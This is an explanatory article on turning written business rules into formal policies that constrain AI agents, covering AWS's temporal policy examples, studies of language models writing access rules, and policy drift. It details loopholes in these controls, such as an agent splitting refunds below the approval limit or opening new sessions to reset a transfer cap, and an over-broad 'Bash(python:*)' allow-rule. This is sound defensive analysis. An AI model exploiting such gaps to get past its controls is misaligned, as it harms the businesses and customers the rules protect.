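The first rule allows refunds only during business hours, which it defines as 9:00 to 17:00 UTC, and only up to $2,500.

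```
permit (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource)
when { time >= 9h && time <= 17h }
when { input.amount <= 2500 };
```

AWS points out that the formula is right only if the tool uses the same unit as the document. The same was true of the online shop's refund limit. The formula also allows a refund at noon on a Sunday, although "business hours" usually excludes weekends. UTC is a strange choice for a bank that deals with Social Security numbers, since in winter these hours run from 4 a.m. to noon in New York, but the document specifies UTC and the translation follows it.

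The second rule forbids a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller for the same account within the previous 15 minutes.

```
permit (principal, action == "initiate_transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 15m "verify_identity"::response {
    input.account: context.input.account,
    output.verified: true
  }
};
```

This is the most precise of the four because the English states both the window and the account, but it still leaves a gap. If a caller passes the check at 10:00 and someone fails it for the same account at 10:05, the formula allows a transfer at 10:07 because a successful check occurred within the previous 15 minutes. A bank would probably want the failure to cancel the earlier success, which Dogwood can express with its "since" operator.

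The third rule blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000.

```
forbid (principal, action == "initiate_transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  sum of input.amount over
    "initiate_transfer"::request within 12h  >  50000
};
```

The sum includes the transfer the engine is evaluating. It covers every account the agent has handled in the session, because the English rule is unclear about whether the limit applies per account or per customer.

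The fourth rule requires a supervisor's approval for a refund of more than $500, recorded for that charge within the last 30 minutes.

```
forbid (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource)
when { input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m "request_approval"::response {
    input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The approval tool takes a charge number but no amount. A supervisor who expects a $600 refund therefore also approves one of $2,500, and the approval stays valid for further refunds on the same charge for the rest of the 30 minutes. The agent can also avoid the rule by splitting a refund into smaller ones. A separate rule limits the agent to three refund attempts per account per hour, so it could pay out $1,500 an hour on one account in a single session without approval, unless the refund tool has its own checks.

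Each formula had to settle points that the English left open:

| Rule | Left open in the English | Choice in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Refund hours | Which days count | All seven |
| Verification | Whether a later failed check matters | It does not |
| Transfer limit | Whether refused or failed transfers count | They count |
| Transfer limit | Whose transfers count | All those in one session |
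| Supervisor approval | What amount the approval covers | Any amount |
| Supervisor approval | How often the agent can use it | Any number of times in 30 minutes |
| No Social Security numbers in dispute filings | How certain the detection must be | A confidence score of at least 0.2 |

The score in the last row comes from Bedrock Guardrails, an Amazon service that classifies text. Its default threshold for this check is 0.2. A threshold this low will catch more real Social Security numbers, but it may also block filings that contain another nine-digit number.

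AWS sensibly advises rule writers to avoid these gaps by stating whether a rule concerns attempts or completed actions, the time window, the person or account it applies to, and the exact threshold. "More than three" and "at least three" differ by one action, and "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three against one account. The bank's transfer limit does not follow two of these recommendations, and the tool translated it anyway. The tool labels rules it cannot express, but Amazon describes no label for rules it had to guess at.

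### A refused transfer that uses up the limit

Amazon acknowledges that the transfer rule doesn't settle whether a blocked transfer counts. The formula counts every attempt, which AWS calls the safer reading for a limit. The post does not work through the consequences, but they follow from the formula. Suppose a verified customer who wants to move $6,000 types an extra zero:

| Time | Requested | Total over 12 hours | Decision |
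|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | $60,000 | $60,000 | Refused |
| 9:05 | $6,000 | $66,000 | Refused |
| 15:00 | $50 | $66,050 | Refused |
| 21:01 | $50 | $6,100 | Allowed |

The customer cannot transfer $50 until the evening, even though no money has moved. Every refusal after the first is a wrong denial, because the rule limits the amount *transferred*, which is still zero.

The customer can get around this by starting a new session, where the total begins at zero, but so can anyone the rule is meant to stop. Three sessions allow $150,000 in one afternoon, and the second and third $50,000 are wrong permits. Changing the policy has a similar effect, because AWS ends all open sessions whenever someone adds or updates a rule about earlier actions, and the new sessions start with an empty history.

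The bank almost certainly meant the limit to apply across sessions, since a handbook for human staff would have no concept of a session. Amazon's list of rules that the tool cannot enforce includes a limit of ten transfers a day "across all of that customer's concurrent sessions". The tool sets that rule aside because it mentions sessions. The $50,000 rule has the same problem but doesn't mention sessions, so the tool translates it into a policy instead of warning the author.

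Refused attempts may not actually count toward the total. AWS says in its guide that a request event is recorded for each "authorized" request and that a denied call produces an error event. If a denied call produces only an error event, the $6,000 transfer at 9:05 goes through. But the engine also includes the current request in its total, so it has to add the request before the outcome is decided, which fits the post better. A bank could check this with two calls in a test environment.

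Counting only completed transfers would be worse. In an Amazon example repeated by InfoQ, three transfers of $2,000 are sent at the same time under a $5,000 limit. None has finished when the engine checks the others, so the total of completed transfers is zero and all three pass. If the engine counts requested transfers instead, it blocks the third because the total would reach $6,000.

The limit of three refund attempts per hour can also keep an account blocked if the agent keeps trying. If refused attempts count, an agent that retries every ten minutes always has more than three attempts in the past hour, so the account stays blocked until the agent stops. In the hospital study, the agent recovered from its mistakes by retrying after a refusal.

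### "Only" written as a permit

The rule on refund hours has a flaw that does not show when the rule stands alone. Under Amazon's convention, a rule that grants an ability becomes a permit, and a rule that limits something becomes a forbid. "Refunds only during business hours" does both, and the tool wrote it as a permit. The verification rule is also a permit, although the English begins with "Do not".

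In Dogwood, as in Cedar, one matching permit is enough. Let A₁ be the refunds that the published permit allows. Suppose the bank later adds a sentence saying that the agent may refund a charge once the customer has filed a dispute, and the tool turns it into a second permit, A₂. With F for all the requests that some forbid matches, the permit set for refunds is now

P = (A₁ ∪ A₂) \ F

A $400 refund at 3 a.m. for a customer who has filed a dispute is outside A₁ but inside A₂, and no forbid applies, so the engine allows it. With a supervisor's approval, it also allows a $9,000 refund. The new sentence has removed both the business-hours restriction and the $2,500 limit for any customer with a dispute, although the original rule is unchanged. Amazon doesn't discuss this case either, but it follows from how the engine combines permits.

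The bank could prevent this by writing the restriction as a forbid:

```
forbid (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource)
unless { time >= 9h && time <= 17h && input.amount <= 2500 };
```

No later permit can override the forbid. The bank would still need a permit for refunds, because a forbid grants nothing. Keeping the conditions in the permit as well would give some protection if someone deleted the forbid.

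### Permissions that nobody wrote down

The post contains six formulas for the bank, of which two are permits, one for refunds and one for transfers, and four are forbids. If these were the whole policy, the agent could only issue refunds of up to $500 during business hours. No permit covers identity checks, so the engine would deny them, and it would also deny every transfer, because transfers require a successful check. The agent also could not request a supervisor's approval or file a dispute.

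The six rules are samples, and a full document might grant the missing permissions. AWS also warns customers in its guide to permit any earlier step that another rule depends on. But a handbook for bank staff is unlikely to say that employees may verify a caller's identity. Staff read a handbook as limits on a job they are already allowed to do, while the engine blocks every action that no rule permits. At least this kind of error shows up the first time someone tries to use the agent.

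### Seven rules at a private bank

A companion post, AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), covers an invented private bank whose agent trades on behalf of wealth advisors. It lists seven rules with a formula for each and does not say whether a person or the translation tool wrote them. In the copy republished by the AI Hub of HKU SPACE, a college in Hong Kong, most of the formulas differ from the English:

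| Written rule | Published formula |
|---|---|
| Load the client's profile and portfolio before any trade | Covers rebalancing a portfolio, but not trades |
| A trade must use a portfolio ID returned by the client lookup | Compares the client's profile ID and ignores the portfolio |
| The market price must be at most one minute old | Requires 30 seconds, and accepts the price of any security |
| At most $60,000 in trades per session | Adds up a "cost" field from price lookups |
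| Trades over $25,000 need approval | A trade of exactly $25,000 needs it too |
| No trading after 15 minutes without contact with the advisor | Permits trading only after 15 minutes without contact |

The last formula is a permit that applies "unless" the advisor has interacted with the agent within 15 minutes, which is the reverse of the rule. The formula for the remaining rule, about buying a security and then selling it at a loss, matches the English, but the table of expected results describes selling and then buying.

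The way the formulas combine is a bigger problem. All seven rules became permits, and five of them cover the trading tool. According to the post, a call goes ahead if "all policies permit". But by AWS's description, the engine needs only one matching permit, so meeting any one of the five conditions is enough. The rule about approval permits any trade below $25,000. The agent could therefore make a $24,000 trade in the wrong client's portfolio without checking the price, although the expected result in the post's table is a refusal. Ten such trades would come to $240,000, four times the session limit. Once the advisor has been away for more than 15 minutes, the reversed rule permits a trade of any size.

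This example was written for a blog, and no bank has lost money on it. However, customers are likely to copy published examples, and a product manager and two engineers who work on the system wrote this one. Even people with that expertise can evidently overlook a reversed condition.

### Rules the tool sets aside

AWS gives four reasons why a rule may have no translation:

- **It isn't about an action.** A requirement to act in the customer's best financial interest gives the engine nothing to test. Amazon suggests putting it in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations.
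- **It asks for a change.** An engine can refuse a dispute filing that contains a Social Security number, but it cannot remove the number and let the filing through.
- **The language lacks the concept.** Dogwood has no days of the week and no calendar of holidays, so it cannot refuse wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays. For the same reason, the bank could not fix the Sunday refunds by rewording its rule.
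- **The engine lacks the information.** The limit of ten transfers across all of a customer's sessions belongs here.

Amazon filters these rules out before translation because a model asked to translate an impossible rule may produce a formula that passes validation but enforces a different rule. This filtering is an advantage over asking a general-purpose model to translate a handbook in one step. It works only if the filter recognizes such rules, and the filter did not catch the $50,000 limit.

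For a rule on this list, Amazon's options are to rewrite it, enforce it with a different control or leave it to people. Leaving it to people can be a problem for a company that bought the agent to replace the people who used to follow the rule. If nobody reads the list, the rules on it stop applying.

### What validation proves

The validator checks that a formula is well formed and that every name in it exists in the schema. Cedar's documentation (Cedar) compares validation to type checking in a programming language such as Java, except that a Cedar policy can run without being validated. AgentCore has a setting that rejects any policy with a finding.

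Such a check would probably reject some of the private bank's formulas, including one that refers to an approval tool missing from the agent's tool list. But if the schema contained all the names, the reversed rule and the sum of price lookups would both pass. AWS says that validation does not confirm that a policy "says what its author meant" and that this judgment stays with the document's owner.

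The tool returns each formula beside its source sentence so the owner can compare them. This helps an owner who can read temporal logic find an error inside a single formula. It won't reveal that a later permit has canceled the word "only", or that no rule permits identity checks, because every formula looks correct next to its own sentence.

Software could help with those errors by analyzing the whole policy, as Cedar's analysis tools do. InfoQ reported in August that these tools do not work on conditions about earlier actions, which is why Amazon made Dogwood a separate language. Losing this analysis is a significant drawback. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that NVIDIA chose Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, partly because software can compare two Cedar policies with a guaranteed answer.

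Amazon has since partly closed the gap. On December 1, 2026, it released a preview of a service called Greenlight. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, standards and logs. Software then flags conflicting rules and looks for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says Greenlight searches every order in which an agent could call its tools.

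Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, relays Amazon's claim that a company will need to test each rule only once. That is true of the rule as encoded in the software. Dickson thinks the mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. The proofs also assume that tools report accurately, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". In the refund example, the two permits do not contradict each other, so a search for conflicts would not flag them. The software could find the 3 a.m. refund if someone separately stated that no refund may happen outside business hours, but the bank would first have to notice that its policy might not already guarantee this.

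Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Greenlight or the Dogwood translator, and Amazon's post gives no error rate. Researchers have measured how accurately models write access rules, but they used other tools.

### Testing in log-only mode

AgentCore has a log-only mode that records decisions without enforcing them. Customers can turn it on for the whole engine or for a single policy. AWS advises against switching existing policies to log-only in a live system, because that removes their protection.

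When rules depend on earlier actions, letting a call through in log-only mode can change the history used for later decisions. For example, when the permission for identity checks is missing, log-only mode runs the check anyway. If the history then records the check as successful, the log will show the transfers that follow as allowed, but the engine will refuse all of them once the bank turns on enforcement. The log would still show the identity checks as refused, so a reviewer should look for refusals of any step that another rule requires.

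Greenlight shows which recorded calls a proposed change would block. This helps find wrong denials, but a new permit blocks nothing, so the list for the dispute rule would be empty. To find wrong permits, the bank has to write down requests that the engine ought to refuse and send them in a test environment. For this policy, these requests would include a refund at 3 a.m., a refund on a Sunday, a second $600 refund on a single approval, and a $50,000 transfer in each of two sessions. The published formulas would refuse only the 3 a.m. refund, and they would allow that too once the bank added its dispute rule.

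## Experiments in which models write access rules

Researchers often measure how well language models write access rules by describing an existing policy to a model and comparing the policy it writes with the original. Comparing their text would be misleading, because rules that look very different can allow the same requests, and one extra wildcard can open an entire storage account.

### Comparing two policies exactly

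The comparison of permit sets that Cedar supports relies on a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none. Given two policies as formulas, it searches for a request that P₁ contains and P₂ does not, and for one that P₂ contains and P₁ does not. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, list the four possible outcomes:

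| Request in P₁ \ P₂ | Request in P₂ \ P₁ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Both policies allow the same requests |
| Found | None | P₁ is more permissive |
| None | Found | P₂ is more permissive |
| Found | Found | "Incomparable": each allows something the other denies |

Suppose the online shop's refund policy allows amounts up to and including 5000 cents, and a model's version allows only amounts below 5000. The solver searches for an amount that one version allows and the other does not, and returns 5000. A tester who tried 100 random amounts between 0 and 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of hitting 5000. A careful tester would try the limit itself, but a real policy has many conditions, and the tester has to guess where the two versions might differ. When the solver finds no difference, that result covers every request, including those a tester would not think to try.

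The solver sometimes runs out of time, as it did on 26 of 546 pairs of Amazon policies in a study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*.

### From policy to English and back

The earlier of these two studies tested GPT-4 on 47 Amazon policies, most of them from user forums. A software engineer wrote a loose English description of each, such as "Requests by Alice to read objects in the public bucket should be allowed." In most cases GPT-4's policy was incomparable with the original, meaning that each allowed some requests the other didn't. Vatsa and colleagues inspected the policies and found that the imprecise descriptions had led to ones that were too broad. GPT-4 did much better when the engineer used a structured notation instead, as in "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/", though writing a rule in that notation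 already involves much of the translation.

These results leave open how much of the error came from the descriptions and how much from the model. The later study, which covers 587 Amazon policies, tried to separate the two by having each model write its own description:

1. The model explains a policy in English.
2. In a fresh session, the model writes a policy from that explanation alone.
3. A solver compares the new policy with the original.

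Most reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, rebuilt an equivalent policy in 86.4% to 93.7% of cases, though Claude apparently did so in only 36.0%. Non-reasoning models succeeded in 15.4% to 45.8% of cases. Grok 3, the best performer, still changed the meaning of about 37 policies.

The explanations gave little sign of these errors. Vatsa and colleagues also had each reasoning model explain the rebuilt policy, then scored how similar the two explanations were. All of these models, including Claude, scored between 90.7% and 96.0%, so policies with nearly the same description can still allow different requests.

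The models did surprisingly badly at predicting single decisions. For each policy they saw 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, and the reasoning models labeled only 59.1% to 67.9% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that cannot tell what a policy allows can still rebuild it by restating each clause in English and then turning the English back into code. This round trip is therefore easier than translating a handbook, whose sentences do not follow the structure of any existing policy.

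The experiment used old models, such as Grok 3 from early 2025, and current models would probably score higher. Most of the 587 policies are altered versions of 41 originals, so they are less varied than one would expect from a set that size.

### A dilemma about specifications

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers draw a general conclusion from the experiment, which they call the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox". The argument runs as follows:

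1. A specification is either complete and unambiguous, or it is not.
2. If it is, existing tools can compile it into a policy, so nobody needs a language model.
3. If it is ambiguous, there is no correct answer against which to check the model's interpretation.
4. A model is therefore either unnecessary or impossible to verify.

They conclude that companies cannot rely on models to write correct policies. They add that administrators also struggle to verify policies written by hand. They built a tool, PolicySummarizer, that describes in readable form what a policy allows.

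The second premise holds for specifications in a formal language, but a handbook could settle every case and still be in English, which ordinary compilers do not accept. The round-trip experiment, for example, treats the model's explanation as a complete specification, but needed another model call to turn that explanation back into a policy.

A rule's owner can often settle an ambiguity, as with "small" in the refund rule, so the third premise's assumption that the ambiguity has to stay does not always hold. Some checks are also possible with an incomplete specification. If a company is certain only that interns must never delete customer records, a solver can test any proposed policy against that requirement and return a violation if there is one.

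### AutoCedar and the album

AutoCedar, a 2026 system by a team that again included Vatsa and Eiers, is meant to complete the specification before anyone writes the policy. The team illustrates it with a musician who shares a new album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track once it is released. The app should deny everything else.

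1. A model proposes a schema, one small declaration at a time.
2. The model maps how the sentences fit together. Being in the band and being the producer are two separate ways to qualify for a download, while the embargo restricts both.
3. The model writes each sentence as a short Cedar condition.
4. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each of these pieces. Software then combines the approved pieces into a target.
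5. A model writes the policy, and a solver checks it against the target. If the check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with an example request.

The target has two parts: the "floors" mentioned in the hospital case, which are the requests L that the policy must allow, and an outer limit U on what it may allow. A policy with permit set P passes if

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

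where ⊆ means that every request in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Let B be downloads by members of the album's band, R downloads by a producer, and E downloads of tracks under embargo. For downloads, L is (B ∪ R) \ E. The document states that it lists every case, so U is the same set and leaves the policy no freedom. When a document does not state whether its list is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.

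The researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy to show the kind of error the solver catches. The solver returned a request in which the producer, who is not in the band, downloads an embargoed track.

If the reviewer had approved a schema based on a misreading of "band member", no later check would have caught the error. For example, a schema could give each user a role, and the condition could test whether that role is "band member". A drummer in any band could then download the album. In the published run, the model instead linked each album to a band and each band to its members, so only members of the album's band qualify. With the simpler schema, the target and the policy would both have used the role, so both would have contained the same error.

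The same run contained a similar mistake about the producer. The reviewer, which was a model, approved a condition that only tests whether the user is a producer, so any producer on the app can download any album that is not under embargo. The researchers later use this condition to show how a correction would work if a reviewer decided that the rule covers only the album's own producer.

#### Results against reference policies

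For a larger test, the researchers wrote 200 sets of rules in a structured form and compiled each into a reference policy. A model then restated the rules in English. AutoCedar and a direct prompt both used GPT-6 Luna with the English text and the correct schema.

| Result | AutoCedar | Direct prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 178 (89%) | 132 (66%) |
| Not equivalent | 19 | 68 |
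| Unfinished | 3 | 0 |

GPT-6 Luna is much newer than the models in the round-trip experiment, but it still had a 34% failure rate with the direct prompt, so better models have not eliminated the problem.

All 19 of AutoCedar's wrong policies satisfied their targets, so the targets were wrong. In 16 cases, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference denies. In two, the target excluded requests that the reference allows, and in one it did both. Therefore, 17 of the 19 policies allowed requests that the reference denies.

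All of these errors got past the review step. The paper does not evaluate human reviewers, so it is unclear whether people would have caught more of them than a model. In a separate study, 14 participants compared excerpts from finished policies and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers, but they did not approve or reject any part of a target.

The 89% may also be too high for ordinary handbooks. The researchers concede that their English texts are more explicit than real requirements. On the other hand, the model that restated the rules could have dropped a condition that no translator could then have recovered.

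They also tested both methods on three sets of real requirements, from which they derived 316 requests with expected decisions. This time each method had to write its own schema. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of them correctly. The direct prompt's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided only 109 correctly. Most of its errors came from the requirements for a medical records system, where it decided 51 of 189 requests correctly. The schema there used generic resources and broad actions, so the policy could not make many of the distinctions in the requirements.

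These results weaken the dilemma without removing it. The AutoCedar paper points out that once a reviewer has approved the whole target, software can join the pieces of L into a valid policy. The second premise holds for that last step, and the company does not need a model there. The model is useful at the earlier stage, where the errors in the 19 wrong policies arose, for drafting the schema and conditions and for exposing questions that the document leaves open.

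### Splitting a rule into its parts

A simpler approach than AutoCedar's also reduces errors. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) used Claude to translate 372 written policies from a public collection, most about a sentence long, into Rego, the language that the widely used engine Open Policy Agent evaluates. Claude first splits each rule into decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. Software checks these parts against a schema before Claude writes any code, then sends errors in the code back to Claude for correction.

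| | Direct prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a policy | 77 of 372 | 206 of 372 |
| Fully correct, out of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Fully correct, out of the 77 that both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |

The direct prompt produced a fully correct policy in fewer than one in six cases, mainly because it usually returned no usable code, which is at least a visible failure. The gap between the two methods was much smaller in cases where both produced a policy.

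When the model did produce code from the direct prompt, it also handled prohibitions poorly. It wrote a working deny rule for only three of eight prohibitions, compared with seven of eight for the pipeline. It also left out the ownership condition in three of five rules about people's own records. These samples are tiny. Given a sentence such as "Nurses may not change prescriptions," the model often wrote only a default that denied everything.

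Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy count this as a failure to enforce the prohibition, although such a policy, on its own, does stop nurses from changing prescriptions. As with the bank's refund hours, the missing deny rule matters only once somebody adds a broader permit, such as one that lets all clinical staff edit records. An exact comparison has to cover the complete policy, and even then it would find the versions with and without the deny rule equivalent until such a permit is added.

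### Policies that pass their tests

In this study, code is "fully correct" if it compiles, meets style rules and passes automatically generated tests for both requests the policy should allow and requests it should deny. A solver does not have to find the policy equivalent to a reference.

The tests are weaker than they sound, because the system builds them from the parts that Claude extracted and then adjusts them to fit the code. Suppose the original sentence is "The assigned nurse may read the chart," and the generated rule allows any nurse. A sensible test would expect a request from an unassigned nurse to be denied. The rule allows the request, so the repair step treats the test as faulty and changes the request until the rule denies it, perhaps by replacing the nurse with a visitor, and the rule then passes. Separate checks against the original sentence look for missing conditions about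 ownership or status, such as "pending", but they can miss other omissions.

Successful compilation is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the code is well formed. An earlier paper, *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), reported that 95.3% of the policies its system wrote compiled.

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one set of models to write policies and different models to write the tests. The 228 public software projects in the study had no written specification, so the models had to infer the rules from code, comments and documentation. After automatic repair, 99% to 100% of the policies passed their language's validator. But policies in Cedar agreed with the tests on only 82.0% to 86.5% of requests, and those in Rego on 76.3% to 80.2%. In OpenFGA, a language that derives access from relationships such as ownership, agreement was 98.2%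 or higher.

A manual review found that 3% to 9% of sampled tests were incorrect, so some disagreements came from errors in the tests. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness either, because both sets of models read the same material and could misread it in the same way. For comparison, between 40.6% and 55.7% of the projects' own human-written policies failed validation, although a file can fail because it is outdated or incomplete, even if its author understood the rule.

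One of the projects, a bookstore, shows how easily a model could omit an exception. The documentation says publishers may view their own books, but a comment in the code adds that a publisher called Dante may also view a particular book owned by William. A policy written from the documentation alone would wrongly deny Dante access to that book. Someone who knows the shop would also have to confirm whether the exception still applies.

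### Automatic repair

Models can also repair existing policies. In *CloudFix*, Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) collected 282 faulty Amazon policies from a support forum. For each policy, they generated a list of requests and the correct decision for each request. A solver finds the policy statement responsible for each wrong decision, and a model rewrites the policy with this diagnosis in its prompt. This process repeats up to five times.

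| Requests on the list | Full repairs without the diagnosis | Full repairs with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

The diagnosis clearly helped with shorter lists. The collapse at 50 requests is weak evidence about current models, because the main experiment used CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023. The lists were also artificial. The researchers generated them from each faulty policy and reversed some of the decisions, so a list could require exceptions that no administrator would want.

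A full repair means that the policy gives the right decision for every request on the list. A policy can do this for ten listed requests and still allow access to an unlisted bucket. In another experiment, Hall and colleagues tested repaired policies on similar requests that the model had not seen, and the policies gave the right decision for 84.9% of them. The failed repairs included policies that had lost deny statements, dropped restrictions on network addresses, or replaced a real user with an invented account.

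### Coverage and faithfulness

Most companies have no reference policy and no list of correct decisions, so they have to check a translation against the text. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) propose two checks in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. A translation has *coverage* if every relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule representing it, and *faithfulness* if the text justifies every formal rule. The checks are meant to catch omitted clauses, added rules that the text does not support, and misstated conditions.

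Their main example forbids an agent from sending a message outside the company if untrusted input has influenced the message and it also contains sensitive data. The formal version is in Datalog, a language for logical rules:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The engine denies action *a* if all three conditions on the right are true. If the translator omits HasSecret, the coverage check still finds a rule for the requirement, but the rule should fail the faithfulness check because the text does not justify blocking messages without sensitive data. If the translator omits the whole rule, only the coverage check can detect the error, because there is no rule to check for faithfulness.

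Palumbo and colleagues guarantee only that the policy is enforced as written, and they report no success rate for the two checks. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) evaluated a similar faithfulness check in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. Their system translates each formal rule back into English, and a separate model call checks whether the source sentence states that rule.

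The translations of 31 out of 714 sentences from four public datasets contained errors. The check flagged about 75 sentences (10.5%), including 26 of the 31 with errors. A person who reviewed only the flagged sentences would read about 49 false alarms and miss five errors. In the team's previous system, tests of a policy's structure caught only 9.2% of planted errors, such as granting access to a patient's whole record when the text mentions only an identifier.

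Habib and colleagues judged whether the models' rules were faithful to the original sentences because comparing them with a single annotator's rules can be unfair, as disagreement among human coders of legislation also suggests. The models' rules matched one annotator's word for word in 30% to 64% of cases, depending on the dataset, but were faithful to the sentences in 95.7%.

A rule that has been checked against its source sentence may still be enforced incorrectly. The engine in this study cannot evaluate conditions, so the system's standard export keeps them only as comments. A permission meant to apply only under a certain condition therefore always applies. A stricter export leaves out conditional permissions, which prevents this error but causes the engine to deny requests that meet the condition.

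### Which errors a solver can find

The errors in these studies fall into five groups. A solver can help with most of them, but only if it has something formal to compare the policy with.

| Error | Example | What a solver can do | What the owner must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition | "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse | Find a request from an unassigned nurse, if a separate requirement excludes it | Whether the condition applies where the text is unclear |
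| Invented rule | A rule gives access to an account nobody mentioned | Show which requests the rule adds | Whether anyone wants that access |
| Name pattern too wide | "project-\*" instead of "project-data/\*" | Produce a name that only the wider pattern matches | Whether that resource belongs to the project |
| Wrong attribute | "Band member" means a member of any band | Nothing, if the target uses the same attribute | What the words refer to |
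| Lost exception | A prohibition has no forbid rule | Find a request that breaks it, if the target includes the prohibition and a permit covers the request | Whether there are exceptions nobody wrote down |

People were leaving conditions out of access rules before language models existed. Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello (2023), in *SoK*, describe an administrator who has to let Bob use a computer between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The policy form has no field for conditions, so the administrator may leave out the hours and give Bob access all day.

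A solver helps most with name patterns, because its answer is easy to understand. An owner may not realize what "project-\*" covers, but will recognize "project-payroll" as a mistake. In Vatsa and colleagues' other example, a request about buckets for logs and backups produces a rule for every bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name, which would also match a bucket called "product-catalog".

A careful reader or a second model can often find omitted conditions, invented rules and errors involving written exceptions by comparing the rule with the text. When the text is ambiguous or doesn't cover something, the owner needs to clarify it. For example, only the musician can confirm that "the producer" means this album's producer, and a reviewer who sees a correctly formed condition called "isProducer" may not think to ask.

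A company without a reference policy could still have two different models translate the same rules with the same schema, then use a solver to find requests on which the two versions disagree. The owner could decide those cases without reading code. This comparison would miss mistakes that both versions share, as it would with two human coders.

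## How correct rules go out of date

A policy can pass every test on the day it takes effect and still be wrong a year later. *Drift* is the distance that grows between an enforced policy and what the organization currently wants. It has four sources:

- The intent changes. After a wave of fraud, the online shop's head of support decides that a manager must approve all refunds on gift cards. Someone updates the handbook, but nobody updates the Cedar policy.
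- Someone edits the policy. The administrator who raised the shop's refund limit for the Swedish team also let every American employee refund $300.
- People or data move. In 2008 the bank Société Générale reported a $7.2 billion trading loss. According to Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, the employee responsible had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and still had access rights from the old job.
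- A tool changes. An update to a tool that runs commands lets the agent choose which program interprets them, and no existing rule covers that choice.

An edit changes the permit set P directly. A transfer changes P without changing the text, because the policy now applies to different people. In the gift-card case, the intent I changes while P stays the same. A tool update can also change I, even if nobody changes their mind, because a request the company was happy to allow now does something else.

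Keeping several copies of a rule adds to the problem. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives the example of three teams that each maintain their own version of a rule in different software. When a threshold changes, it is updated in two of the versions but not the third. The paper proposes generating all three from one source. AutoCedar's record of which source sentence each rule came from would also help, provided somebody knows that the sentence has changed.

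### Repairs that grant too much

Administrators make many changes to access settings because someone can't open a file they need and is waiting for a fix. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) used online forums and mailing lists to study how administrators handle these problems. In 38.1% of the cases, the fix granted too much access and created a security hole, according to *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023).

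People who ask for help on a forum are probably stuck, so the rate for all repairs may be lower than the rate on the forum. But other administrators copy what they find there. In one thread about the Apache web server, the top-voted answer was to turn off access control completely.

Xu and colleagues found that many of the bad fixes came from trial and error, and they blame error messages that explain too little. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user could not download a video from a file server, and the log contained only "Permission denied". The cause was a setting that blocked files whose names matched a certain pattern. The administrator did not know this and tried several other changes, some of which opened the server to more people. Loosening one setting after another until the download works does not show whether the last change was necessary.

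Shen and colleagues then examined five widely used server programs. Depending on the program, between 14% and 65% of the places where the code refuses access logged nothing under normal settings. Logged messages usually left out who had been refused. The researchers built a tool that adds the missing details and tested it with 32 administrators on six real problems. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages. In the hospital experiment, an error message identifying the broken rule also helped the agent correct its call, so the same detail could help both the agent and the person who maintains its policy.

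Even when the message is clear, an administrator has to choose among several fixes. Shen, Shan and Zhou's *Multiview* (2023) describes a volunteer, Alice, who needs to read the applications submitted in 2021. An administrator could give her access to that one folder, give her access to the folder for all years, or add her to the staff group. Any of these would resolve her complaint, but the last would let her see everything that staff can see. The study's tool lists possible fixes and shows what else each would allow. Among 20 participants, nine of them graduate students, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44% to 2%. The researchers tested their own tools on small groups, but both drops are large.

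### Allow-rules in Claude Code

Users of coding agents make similar repairs, but to stop interruptions rather than refusals. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs many commands, and a user who is tired of answering can write an *allow-rule* that approves a whole class of them. For example, a user who wants to run a test script might add `Bash(python:*)`, which approves any shell command that starts with "python". But a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start any other program, so the rule permits almost anything.

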